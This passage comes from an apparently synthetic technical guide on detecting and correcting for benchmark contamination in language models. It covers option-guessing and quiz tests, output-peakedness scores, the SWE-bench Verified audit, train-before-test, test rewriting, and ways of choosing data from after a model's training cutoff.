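| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Only three scores exceeded the cutoff, and Qwen2.5-3B's 0.41 on MMLU barely did. Its 0.67 on ARC-Challenge was well above the scores of the other 13 models, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.27.

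Scores near the cutoff are hard to interpret because the options often resemble each other. In the ARC example, every option starts with the Sun. The guess "The Sun heats the water" would share only "The Sun" with the hidden option but would score 2 × 2 ÷ (5 + 4) = 0.44. On a benchmark full of such questions, a model could exceed the cutoff without recalling any options.

Sun and colleagues also ran Min-K% and a test of example order, both based on probabilities. Min-K% flagged three other models on ARC-Challenge, and the order test flagged one on TruthfulQA. No two tests flagged the same model on the same benchmark.

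In *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025), Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues checked a related test on known leaks. They chose 600 questions that a model had answered incorrectly, trained it on half of them for ten passes, and asked it to regenerate the answer options. The test's F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of leaks found, stayed above 81% across four models and two benchmarks, compared with 67% for flagging every question.

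However, ten passes is heavy exposure, and they chose the detection threshold on the same experiments. They also tried flagging a question if either of two tests flagged it. This found more leaks but usually lowered the F1 score, probably because it also raised more false alarms.

### Picking the original from reworded copies

A model may recognize a text that it can't reproduce. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Data Contamination Quiz*, test recognition with a five-option quiz (DCQ). One option is the original item, three are versions in which GPT-4 replaced words with synonyms, and the fifth is "none of the provided options".

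One example prompt asks the model to pick the option that exactly matches an item in the XSum test split. In the original, the hotel chain Premier Inn is "investing £35m in opening three new hotels and revamping two others" in Edinburgh. In the three reworded versions, it is "allocating" or "spending" the money, or the hotels are to be refurbished or modernized. All four options mean the same thing, so a model that consistently picks the original may be remembering its wording.

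Models also prefer some positions in a list, so Golchin and Surdeanu first give a quiz in which all four versions are reworded. On 100 AG News training items, GPT-4 chose A 29 times, "none" 71 times, and B, C and D never. They then put the originals in the neglected positions. GPT-4 picked them 88 times in position B, 80 in C and 75 in D. The highest count is their upper estimate of contamination. The lower estimate corrects for chance:

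lower estimate = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of originals chosen in the best position, and pₑ is the share of choices that position received when it held only reworded text. If these are 87% and 8%, the lower estimate is 0.79 ÷ 0.92, or about 86%.

To test the quiz, researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two datasets published after the models' training data cutoffs. The models picked the original for 70% to 87% of the items they had seen. When prompted to continue the same items, they reproduced at most 1% of them. In quizzes containing only unseen items, they picked the original at most 5% of the time.

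The false-positive rate was higher when half the items were unseen. The published precision and recall imply that the models then picked the original for 10% to 26% of the unseen items. The reason is unclear, but the higher rate makes a verdict on a single item less reliable than the first control suggests.

GPT-4's results are harder to interpret. It picked the original for 51% to 95% of the items in seven public datasets. But GPT-4 had written the reworded options, so it may have recognized the one version it did not write. The controlled experiment does not rule this out because it tested only GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

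### Measuring how alike repeated answers are

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization or Memorization*, proposed contamination detection via output distribution (CDD), which prompts the model with only the test question, such as a math problem from GSM8K. The researcher collects one reference answer, generated by always choosing the most probable token, and 50 answers sampled with some randomness. If the model has memorized a solution, the sampled answers should closely resemble the reference.

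The difference between two answers is the number of tokens that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. The score, called peakedness, is

peakedness = (answers within 0.05 × *l* edits of the reference) ÷ (all random answers)

where *l* is the length of the longest answer, up to 100 tokens. For answers of 100 tokens, five edits are allowed. Dong and colleagues flag a question if the score is above 0.01, so a single close answer out of 50 is enough.

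They reported an AUC of 0.76 for programming and 0.85 for mathematics on models fine-tuned on leaked questions, higher than the other detectors they tried scored. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, found much weaker results with smaller models. He fine-tuned models with 70 to 410 million parameters on mathematics and programming problems, repeating the leaked ones up to ten times. The table shows how accurately each method separated seen from unseen GSM8K problems for the largest model after three passes, where guessing would give 50%.

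| Share of weights trained | Copies of each leaked problem | CDD | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19% | 1 | 50% | 58% |
| 0.19% | 10 | 51% | 78% |
| 5.9% | 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 5.9% | 10 | 92% | 100% |
| All | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| All | 10 | 96% | 100% |

CDD detected nothing with one copy, even when perplexity separated the two groups perfectly. After the lightest training, the model had learned the style of GSM8K solutions but had not memorized the problems, and it wrote a different answer each time.

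Model size may explain some of the disagreement, since Dong and colleagues mostly used models with about 7 billion parameters. They also pooled items from different models, which puts perplexity at a disadvantage because its normal level varies between models. Sela instead compared seen and unseen problems within one model.

CDD can also raise false alarms when answers are short. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.95, it will repeat a particular 100-token answer only about 0.6% of the time, but a five-token answer about 77% of the time. Golchin and Surdeanu say that CDD flags nearly everything on classification and other tasks with little variety in their answers, so it can't be used for the many FLAN tasks with one-word answers.

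### Why recall is stronger evidence than failure

The evidential value of a result depends on how likely it is with and without exposure:

odds of exposure afterwards = odds beforehand × P(result if seen) ÷ P(result if unseen)

Suppose a model can continue one in 100 of the items it has seen, about the rate in the controlled experiment with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and one in 10,000 unseen items by luck (an invented figure). If the probability that it has seen an item starts at 50%, a successful continuation raises that probability to 99%, while a failure lowers it only to 49.8%. A model that has seen all of 100 items still has a 37% chance of continuing none of them, assuming the items are independent.

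A model can fail to complete a dataset's items for reasons unrelated to its training data. Golchin and Surdeanu found that a November 2023 version of GPT-4 often declined to complete items that the June version had completed. Later training can also hide memorization, as it appears to have done in Qwen3-8B. Prompt-based detectors did no better than chance in Shi and colleagues' tests on OLMo 2.

Calling a model clean because it passed is therefore risky. Sun and colleagues kept 10 of their 14 models as "uncontaminated" because none of the three tests had flagged them, but this shows only that the tests found no sign of contamination.

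Successful recall shows that the model saw the text, but not that it saw the dataset. XSum's summaries come from BBC news articles, so a model could have learned the sentence about Premier Inn from the BBC's website. Even then, the model has still seen the answer to the summarization task. But recalling an AG News story does not show that the model saw its topic label, particularly when the prompt supplies the label.

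### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI published the audit that led it to abandon SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from public Python projects. It had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. One task, from the Django project, had tests that required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that the parameter had been added around Django 4.1.

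OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, the tests and the original human-written fix, along with 15 turns to draw out details. One judge model rated how much the answers revealed, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself. All three models reproduced parts of the fixes or descriptions for some tasks, but OpenAI gives no overall rate, and its published examples vary in strength as evidence.

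- Gemini received only a task's identification number. It described the problem, a username check that accepted a trailing line break, and gave the corrected pattern. The number does not reveal the subject, so this is hard to explain without exposure.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a two-line comment from the Astropy project word for word. A lucky guess is very unlikely, but the comment was in code that the fix deleted. The model could have learned it from an older copy of Astropy without seeing the fix.
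- GPT-5.2 received a task number and a hint that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing. It proposed the same new condition as the original fix, including a check for a missing password that the hint did not mention. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, but the model put the condition too early in the function. A programmer might also have thought of checking both fields.

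The same procedure found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, and no model reproduced a complete fix. This suggests less exposure, although longer or more complicated fixes would also be harder to recall.

### Testing new items for comparison

The best protection against false positives is to run the same test on comparable items written after the training cutoff. The model can't have seen these, so its success rate on them shows how often it succeeds by guessing.

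Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, used TS-Guessing to compare new questions with three older benchmarks. They generated the new questions from machine learning and finance textbooks, and tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on both the new and the older questions. They used only questions with short, numerical or mathematical options, and counted only exact matches.

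All three models guessed far fewer hidden options on the new questions, but still got some right. Islam and colleagues suspect that the options sometimes follow a pattern. For example, a model that sees 10%, 20% and 30% could easily guess 40%. Also, Gemini wrote the new questions and Claude checked them, so these two models may have found the wrong options easier to guess than if someone else had written them.

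The older benchmarks could also have more predictable options, so exposure may not explain the whole difference. As with membership inference, the new items need to match the old ones closely, and the prompts and scoring must be identical. Suppose a model correctly guesses 18 of 100 hidden options in an old benchmark and 3 of 100 in a well-matched new set. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 23, which is good evidence of exposure. If it correctly guesses 15 of the new options instead, the 3-point difference could easily be due to chance.

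For example, if the test asks a model for the hypothesis about Joey Heindle, the comparison items would be new biographies, with hypotheses written by people who followed the same instructions as the original writers.

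## Can you correct for exposure that you cannot rule out?

You can correct for it only in part. Training every model on the same task data before comparing them removes much of the effect of earlier training on that task, but it does not remove memorized test answers. If the base model may have seen the fine-tuning examples themselves, the best remedy is to repeat the experiment on a base model that has not.

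### Giving every model the same practice

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) start from the view that nobody can reliably detect or prevent task exposure, so they propose equalizing it by fine-tuning every model on the same ample task data before testing. Later work calls this train-before-test.

They tried it on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers began to report instruction data in pre-training at about that time. To compare models of different sizes, they fitted the equation

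accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + error

Here *C* is the computation used in pre-training, *r* is the accuracy of guessing, and *c* is the point at which models start to beat guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation.

The practice data were about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions for GSM8K. Each model was trained for three passes over the data.

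| Comparison | Lead on MMLU | Lead on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones, as released | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| The same models after equal practice | under 1 point | under 1 point |
| Older models with one pass of practice over the same models without it | 8.6 points | 22.3 points |
| Both groups after further equal practice | under 1 point | under 1 point |

The last two rows show a test of the method. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues deliberately gave some older models an advantage about as large as the newer models' real one, then removed it by training both groups further. This was an easy case because the same data created and removed the advantage. A developer's private instruction data may differ from the data a researcher uses to correct for it.

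Another experiment suggests that much of the lead came from familiarity with a format. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, two other multiple-choice benchmarks, the standard test compares the probabilities a model assigns to each answer. Newer models had no significant lead on this test. When the same questions were presented with lettered options, as in MMLU, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Memorization of the questions cannot easily explain this difference, because the questions were the same in both formats.

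### Using it in a fine-tuning experiment

The same idea can test whether a fine-tuning dataset does more than provide practice:

adjusted gain = score after new dataset and practice data − score after practice data alone

Suppose a new dataset raises a model's score from 40% to 60%. After both versions are trained on the practice data, the untuned model scores 57% and the tuned model scores 59%. The adjusted gain is 2 points, so fairly ordinary practice could account for most of the original 20-point gain. But this measure would give almost no credit to a dataset designed to teach the task, so it makes sense to report both gains.

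A small adjusted gain does not prove that the original gain came only from familiarity. Six hundred thousand worked problems may teach a model some mathematics, and the untuned model may have caught up by learning the same skills. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assume that beyond some amount, more task training makes no difference, and they take the convergence of older and newer models as evidence. The experiment with lettered options supports their interpretation for multiple-choice tests, but they have no equivalent experiment for GSM8K.

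Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They measured how well two benchmarks agree with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) ÷ all pairs

Average agreement between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks would then agree on which of two models is better 88% of the time, up from 76%. Zhang and colleagues could have caused part of this increase by dropping six benchmarks for anomalies, such as a lack of improvement in over a fifth of the models. More convincingly, they ranked the base models before fine-tuning by how well they predicted text from 2025, which none of them could have seen. That ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (τ = 0.78).

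*Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) also gives a theoretical argument for the method. It treats benchmarking as a game in which developers can spend resources to raise a particular score. With ordinary testing, the game has no stable outcome, because some developer can always gain by changing its plan. With equal tuning before the test, the game has exactly one stable outcome under mild conditions, and that outcome ranks models by their underlying quality.

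### Where equal practice falls short

The practice data have to suit the test. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, practice with mostly four-option questions reduced the newer models' lead only from 3.6 to 2.4 points. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut the test questions to four options each, the remaining lead was 1.6 points and no longer statistically significant.

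Many benchmarks have no suitable training data, and AIME, the mathematics competition, has no official training set. Where several sets would do, the choice affects the score. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points. This is a weaker objection than it sounds, because a thousand examples is far from ample, and an experiment with only one model cannot show whether the choice of data would change which of two models scores higher.

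A more serious problem is that giving every model the same fine-tuning does not erase memorized test items, and can even increase the advantage they give. In Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment, the contaminated models had almost no advantage before equal fine-tuning but led by up to 4 points after it. An evaluator using train-before-test would have counted that lead as ability.

Giving models the same fine-tuning also does not necessarily cancel the effect of earlier exposure to the training split. When Akter and colleagues did this with two models, the one that had already seen some of the examples scored 4.25 points higher on the harder benchmarks. Evidently, more task training could still improve scores on those benchmarks.

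### Practice on the test questions themselves

Wang and Heckel propose a two-stage version that needs no training set. It uses reinforcement learning on the benchmark's questions, without their answers.

1. The model trains on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it what a valid answer looks like.
2. The model generates 32 answers to each test question. The most common one counts as correct, and training rewards every answer that matches it.

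In the bakery problem used earlier, if 14 of the 32 answers are 72 and no other number is as common, the model receives a reward for answering 72. If the most common answer were 48, which is incorrect, the model would receive a reward for answering 48.

The single labelled question is essential for unfamiliar tasks. On a benchmark of hospital cases, Wang and Heckel skipped the stage that uses it for one small model, which then learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time, because unanimous answers earn a perfect reward whether or not they are right. With both stages, Gemma-3-1B's accuracy on these cases rose from 21.9% to 42.3%. Doctors would have had to label a conventional training set.

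Changing the labelled question moved the MATH-500 score by less than a point. In the one case timed, the method took 6.6 times as long as a plain test, while fine-tuning on a large mathematics collection took about 32 times as long. It does not suit programming, where two correct programs can look quite different and a majority vote means little.

Wang and Heckel used the method to re-examine published fine-tuning gains in mathematics. In the original papers, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. After all the models had gone through both stages, the gap nearly vanished. Models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, however, stayed ahead.

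The 27 points are a poor baseline, because they come from other groups' tests with other prompts. As Wu and colleagues found, the prompt template alone could change this base model's MATH-500 score by more than 20 points. The same problem is visible in a comparison with a Llama model:

| MATH-500 | Published score | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B, further trained on mathematics text | 0.6% | 40.5% |
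| The same model after RL (Oat-Zero) | 50.0% | 46.3% |
| Difference | 49.4 points | 5.8 points |

The base model scored 0.6% mainly because it was not giving answers the scoring program could use. The RL-trained model lost almost 4 points after extra practice, which is strange and suggests that the test conditions differed. Even so, its lead over the base model shrank from 49 points to 6, so that lead cannot have been mostly mathematical ability unless a few hundred steps of practice taught the base model that ability too.

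Training on the test questions raises an obvious worry about overfitting. Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH-500 and found almost the same accuracy on the other half. An older result points the same way: *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* (2024) found that pre-training on the unlabelled text of a test set gave no unfair advantage in text classification, compared with similar text from outside it. (In the RL method, however, the majority vote supplies a label.)

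Neither result deals with answers memorized in pre-training. If MATH-500 leaked, both halves probably leaked, so a model would still score about the same on each. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of the benchmark's questions from memory, and if it recalls an answer in most of its attempts, the vote will reward that answer. The method may therefore equalize memorization among models derived from the same base, but it would give that whole family an advantage over an uncontaminated family.

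### Removing the overlap and training again

When the suspect material is in the fine-tuning data, a researcher can delete it, repeat the fine-tuning and check whether the conclusion still holds. Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* for CoDIT, their method for writing better answers to existing instructions. At each step, CoDIT favours words to which a fine-tuned model assigns a much higher probability than its base model does.

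Their 250,333 instructions come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Some of those conversations contained benchmark prompts. Exact copies covered 26 of the 80 prompts in MT-Bench and 191 of the 805 in AlpacaEval 2.0, but only 2 of the 1,024 in WildBench. (In all three benchmarks, another language model judges the answers.)

Ichinose and colleagues removed every instruction that shared at least 80% of its 13-character runs with a benchmark prompt. They then trained Llama 3.1-8B again on 80,000 examples from each filtered dataset.

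| Fine-tuning data | Original size | AlpacaEval win rate: before → after | WildBench score: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoDIT, answers from Gemma 3 | 250,333 | 72.9% → 69.6% | 54.1 → 52.1 |
| CoDIT, answers from Qwen3-8B | 250,333 | 55.3% → 53.5% | 48.3 → 46.8 |
| Gemma-2-LMSYS (similar instructions, ordinary answers) | 453,861 | 31.9% → 30.1% | 36.2 → 33.8 |
| WebR-Pro (rewritten web text) | 87,498 | 34.5% → 35.9% | 37.2 → 39.4 |

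CoDIT's lead is far too large for the overlap to explain. The drop in its scores is harder to interpret, because the filtered run also used less than a third of the data. WildBench is a helpful check here. It had hardly any overlap, yet CoDIT's scores fell there too, so the smaller dataset probably accounts for much of the drop. To separate the two causes, a researcher needs one more run, on a random unfiltered sample of the same size:

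effect of overlap = score with random sample − score with filtered sample

The filter compares characters, so it would miss most paraphrases. It also does not change the base model. LMSYS-Chat-1M is public, and this check cannot show whether Llama 3.1 was already trained on the conversations. Filtering the pre-training data in the same way would mean repeating the pre-training, which few people outside the large developers can afford. Even Droste and colleagues, who had the whole corpus, withdrew their GPQA scores rather than repeat it.

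### Rewriting the test questions

If a model has memorized test questions, changing them should reduce its advantage. Sun and colleagues tested 20 ways of doing so on 10 models and five benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model on the original test questions, then compared its results question by question using two measures:

fidelity = share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, on the original and the new version

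resistance = share of new questions on which the model gets the same result before and after contamination

A rewrite should score high on both. The table shows results after three passes through the test questions.

| Change | ARC-Challenge: fidelity | ARC-Challenge: resistance | MMLU: fidelity | MMLU: resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
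| Synonyms | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Six changes at once | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| A new question that requires analysis | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.96 |

Light edits hardly helped. None of the 16 methods meant to preserve a question's meaning was significantly more resistant to contamination than the unchanged test on all five benchmarks. Singh also found that paraphrasing barely reduces score inflation. Writing new questions worked much better, but it produced a different test. For example, a question asking for the products of hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide was replaced with one asking how that reaction compares with other acid-base reactions.

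Heavy editing can also introduce errors. One edit set the question "At what age can you vote?" in the United States, which made the benchmark's original answer wrong.

The resistance figures probably overstate the problem a little. They include every answer that changed, even answers that became wrong and any that changed because the extra training altered the model generally. The contamination was also recent, whereas the effect of a leak in pre-training may have faded over trillions of later tokens.

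The safest design for a fine-tuning experiment keeps the original test and adds the rewritten one. If fine-tuning raises the score by 12 points on the original questions and by 11 on well-made variants, recall of the original wording explains little of the gain. If the score on the variants rises by only 3 points, recall is a serious possibility, though the variants may just be harder. Kocyigit and Yildirim compare GSM8K and GSMPlus in this way.

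### Repeating the experiment on another base model

All these methods leave the base model's history unchanged. The alternative is to run the same fine-tuning on two base models that differ only in that history:

effect of earlier exposure = gain of the exposed model − gain of the unexposed model

The unexposed model's gain is also what most researchers wanted to measure in the first place. Hewitt and colleagues used a rough version of this design when they tested an OLMo model pre-trained without deliberate instruction data. It was rough because Llama 2 and OLMo differ in many other ways.

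A closer match is available for FLAN. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained models on 25 corpora and released all the models. Two of the corpora are Dolma 1.7 with and without FLAN. Each corpus has models in 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and the largest size has three complete training runs with different random seeds. A researcher could fine-tune the models trained with and without FLAN on a FLAN task and directly measure how much the earlier exposure changes the gain.

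The repeated runs matter because chance alone can produce sizeable differences. Magnusson and colleagues found that scores on a benchmark could vary between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points. With three runs of each kind, the difference between the two averages then has a standard error of

√(2²/3 + 2²/3) ≈ 1.6 points

and the exposed and unexposed models would have to differ by about 4.5 points to be distinguishable at the usual 95% level. Averaging over several tasks should help.

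These models also had little exposure to FLAN. The largest trained on about 100 billion tokens. If FLAN kept its share of Dolma 1.7, it supplied under 1 billion of those, spread through the whole run. OLMo 2 7B trained on about 8.5 billion FLAN tokens at the end of its training. Finding no effect in the small models would therefore be weak evidence that FLAN had no effect on OLMo 2. The Index models with and without instruction data are a useful second pair, with much more exposure, but comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one dataset.

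### Matching the design to the exposure

| Design | Training split | Test split | Task | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train-before-test | Partly, if more training makes no further difference | No, and it may bring out memorized answers | Yes, with suitable data | No |
| RL on the test questions | Partly, on the same condition | No, and it may reward recall | Yes, except where voting fails | No |
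| Filtering the fine-tuning data and retraining | No | Only test items in the fine-tuning data | No | No |
| Rewritten test questions | No | Partly | No | No, if the answer depends on the same fact |
| Matched base models | Yes, if only one has seen the examples | Yes, if only one has seen the questions | Yes, if only one has had the practice | Rarely, because both corpora usually contain the facts |

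Matched base models correct for the most, but few such pairs exist, and most are small. With a model such as Qwen3, whose weights are public but whose training data are not, a researcher can combine two of the other designs. For example, a researcher comparing two mathematics datasets could fine-tune a copy of the model on each, give both copies the same further practice, and test them on original and altered problems. If the same copy scores higher on both sets of problems, format practice and recalled wording are unlikely to explain the difference. The model may still have seen one of the two datasets in pre-training, and this combined design cannot determine whether it did.

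## How do you choose data from after the training cutoff?

Text that did not exist when a model's training ended cannot have been in its training data. A researcher can therefore avoid having to work out what a model has seen by using material newer than its training cutoff, the date after which the developer says the training data contain nothing. This works only if the date covers every stage of training and the material was really new when it appeared. It also does not remove task exposure. A mathematics problem written last week is new to the model, but the model has probably been trained on thousands of others.

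### What a published cutoff means

Developers use "cutoff" to mean different things. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares the published cutoff dates for ten models. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives February 2025 as the end of the model's reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the end of its training data. A researcher who relied on the earlier date would treat five months of training data as unseen.

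Second-hand lists also give conflicting dates. *ORQA* (2026), a benchmark of professional knowledge, uses January 2025 for the same model. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) uses a blog's date of March 2024 for Gemma 3, but *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) reports Google's own date as August 2024. It also reports two dates for AI21's Jamba Large 1.7, five months apart, from different sources. Asking the model is also unreliable. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave its cutoff as September 2021, almost three years before the date OpenAI states.

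A cutoff may also cover only some of the training. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call cutoffs a guideline rather than a guarantee, because the date may refer to pre-training while later stages use newer data, such as users' ratings of answers. For example, OpenAI states a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, but discloses that it collected some of the training data as late as 6 August, four weeks before the release.

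### Why a knowledge test cannot replace the date

If the published cutoff is doubtful, a researcher can ask the model about events from successive months and see when its answers get worse. Li and colleagues do this with 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial news and markets, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They fit a line to the monthly scores that starts level, slopes down and ends level again, and take the first month at the lower level as the boundary of the model's knowledge.

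| Model | Stated knowledge cutoff | Stated end of training data | Measured boundary | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | Some data up to 6 August 2026 | June 2026 | 3 September 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | None found | June 2026 | 9 July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | July 2025 | February 2025 | 15 October 2025 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | None found | None found | March 2026 | 14 August 2026 |

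Both GPT models could answer questions about events after their stated cutoffs, though the gaps are slightly smaller than they look because the boundary is the first month the model does badly on, not the last it does well on. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 is more concerning because the test missed five months of training data. The model's score fell from 37.0% for January 2025 to 27.2% for February, close to the 25% expected from guessing, although its training data continued until July. The data probably contained too little about recent events for the model to learn them reliably.

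The opposite approach, measuring which version of a text a model predicts best, has the same limitation. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023. They measured each model's perplexity on every version and called the month with the lowest perplexity the effective cutoff. For models trained on the Pile, this was March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that corpus. The RedPajama model's training data included a copy from March 2023, but the model predicted versions from 2019 best.

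The cause was that web crawls from 2023 still contained years-old versions of Wikipedia pages, often on other websites, and that deduplication missed many near-identical copies. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama were versions from before 2023. An effective cutoff of 2019 indicates how current the model's answers are, but a researcher who fine-tuned on Wikipedia text from 2021 would still be using articles the model had very likely seen. The date of the newest document in the corpus is what matters for prior exposure, even if few documents are that recent.

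The code for this measurement is public, and *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) applied it to five more models.

Pęzik and colleagues also hoped to detect separate training stages. They asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, scored the answers from 0 to 2, and used a program to find dates when the average changed abruptly. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. They suggest that the first drop may mark the end of the initial pre-training and the second the end of a later, more limited update.

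This interpretation is doubtful. In their results, eleven models from nine developers have their first drop on either 19 or 26 February 2023, and nine developers are unlikely to have ended a training stage in the same week. More probably, the questions became harder then, or the amount of news text available to all the developers changed.

The release date is a firmer limit because, as Paleka and colleagues point out, the weights of a published model cannot contain anything written after it came out. Most companies that offer models only as a service also keep the weights of each named version fixed, though they may add newer facts through the system prompt, the hidden instructions sent with a user's request.

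### When older datasets get better scores

Release dates can also be evidence that a model has seen existing datasets. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan tested 12 models, from early versions of GPT-3 to Vicuna, on 16 classification datasets. In 136 of the 192 combinations, the dataset was released before the model's training data was collected, and in the other 56 it was released afterwards. Models beat a program that always gives the most common label significantly more often on the older datasets. On newer datasets with no sign of leakage, they rarely beat it by a statistically significant margin.

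Newer datasets might be harder, since researchers often create a benchmark because the existing ones have become too easy. Li and Flanigan therefore left out tasks known to be difficult for language models, such as GSM8K. They also found no relation between release year and the accuracy of conventionally fine-tuned models on the remaining datasets (R² = 0.001). This only partly answers the objection, because sixteen datasets is a small sample and a task with unusual labels can be easy to learn from thousands of examples but hard to perform from a short instruction.

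A comparison between two versions of GPT-3 is more convincing. From davinci-001 to davinci-002, scores rose on datasets from before 2021 but fell on later ones. Training on older tasks can explain this split, but a difference in difficulty alone cannot, because both versions were tested on the same datasets.

The same reasoning suggests a general check, which is to give dated questions to two models with different cutoffs. Both models should get worse at the same point if the questions became harder then, but each should get worse after its own cutoff if exposure is responsible.

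An older model can also serve as a control, but only if it can answer some of the questions. Li and colleagues gave their financial questions to four Qwen2.5 models released before the period in question. From the first four months to the last four, these models' average accuracy fell by 3.3 points, while that of GPT-5.6 Sol fell by 46.8. But the older models were already scoring close to chance, so their accuracy could hardly have fallen much further even if the later questions were harder.

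A dataset can also reach a developer before its official release. Li and Flanigan noticed that later GPT-3 versions did unexpectedly well on FOMC, a dataset published after the models' training data was collected. Its creators had tested GPT-3 models on it before releasing it, and Li and Flanigan suspect, without proof, that OpenAI trained on those queries. The possibility is a good reason not to send unpublished test questions to a company if the questions are meant to test its future models.

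### When the drop disappears

A model may have seen a dataset even if its scores do not drop after the training cutoff. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs.

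They then made simpler questions by blanking out terms in the abstracts of such papers. On papers from an earlier benchmark, three models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower when the paper was newer than the cutoff. On 400 papers from the researchers' own collection, three other models dropped only 0.7 to 2.3 points. Rewriting the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, also removed the clear drop there, even though the same solutions still worked.

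To find out whether rewriting hid real exposure, they used OLMo 2 7B Instruct, whose training data are public. They chose 40 papers from those data and estimated which training documents had most influenced the model's answers about them. The source paper ranked first among 10,000 sampled documents 77.5% of the time for fill-in questions, but only 17.5% of the time for questions that a language model wrote about the same papers.

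Seeing a paper in training may help a model little with a question that takes five or more steps to solve, so the flat scores may mean that this exposure hardly mattered for the test. They don't show that the papers were new to the model. Writing new questions from old articles changes the wording but not the age of the facts.

### Questions from last month's news

*FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tests whether the fine-tuning services of OpenAI and Google can teach a model new facts. Wu and colleagues took about 2,000 Associated Press articles from September 2024. For each article, they asked GPT-4o to write a question and a short answer about a fact that the article reported for the first time. GPT-4o then checked the questions, and Wu and colleagues removed any that it could already answer. They used a random 50 of the 277 questions left.

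Wu and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from August and July 2024, so the articles were new to both models regardless of the stated cutoffs. They fine-tuned each model on the questions for up to 30 passes and tested it on the same questions, on reworded ones, and on questions with the year moved into the future, which the model should decline to answer. They also invented 25 people with random names and six random facts each, such as height and occupation, so these facts are new to any model, whatever its cutoff.

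| Test after fine-tuning | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, original questions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| News, reworded | 98% | 66% | 56% |
| News, year changed | 4% | 10% | 6% |
| Invented people, original questions | 100% | 99% | 91% |
| Invented people, reworded | 89% | 35% | 19% |

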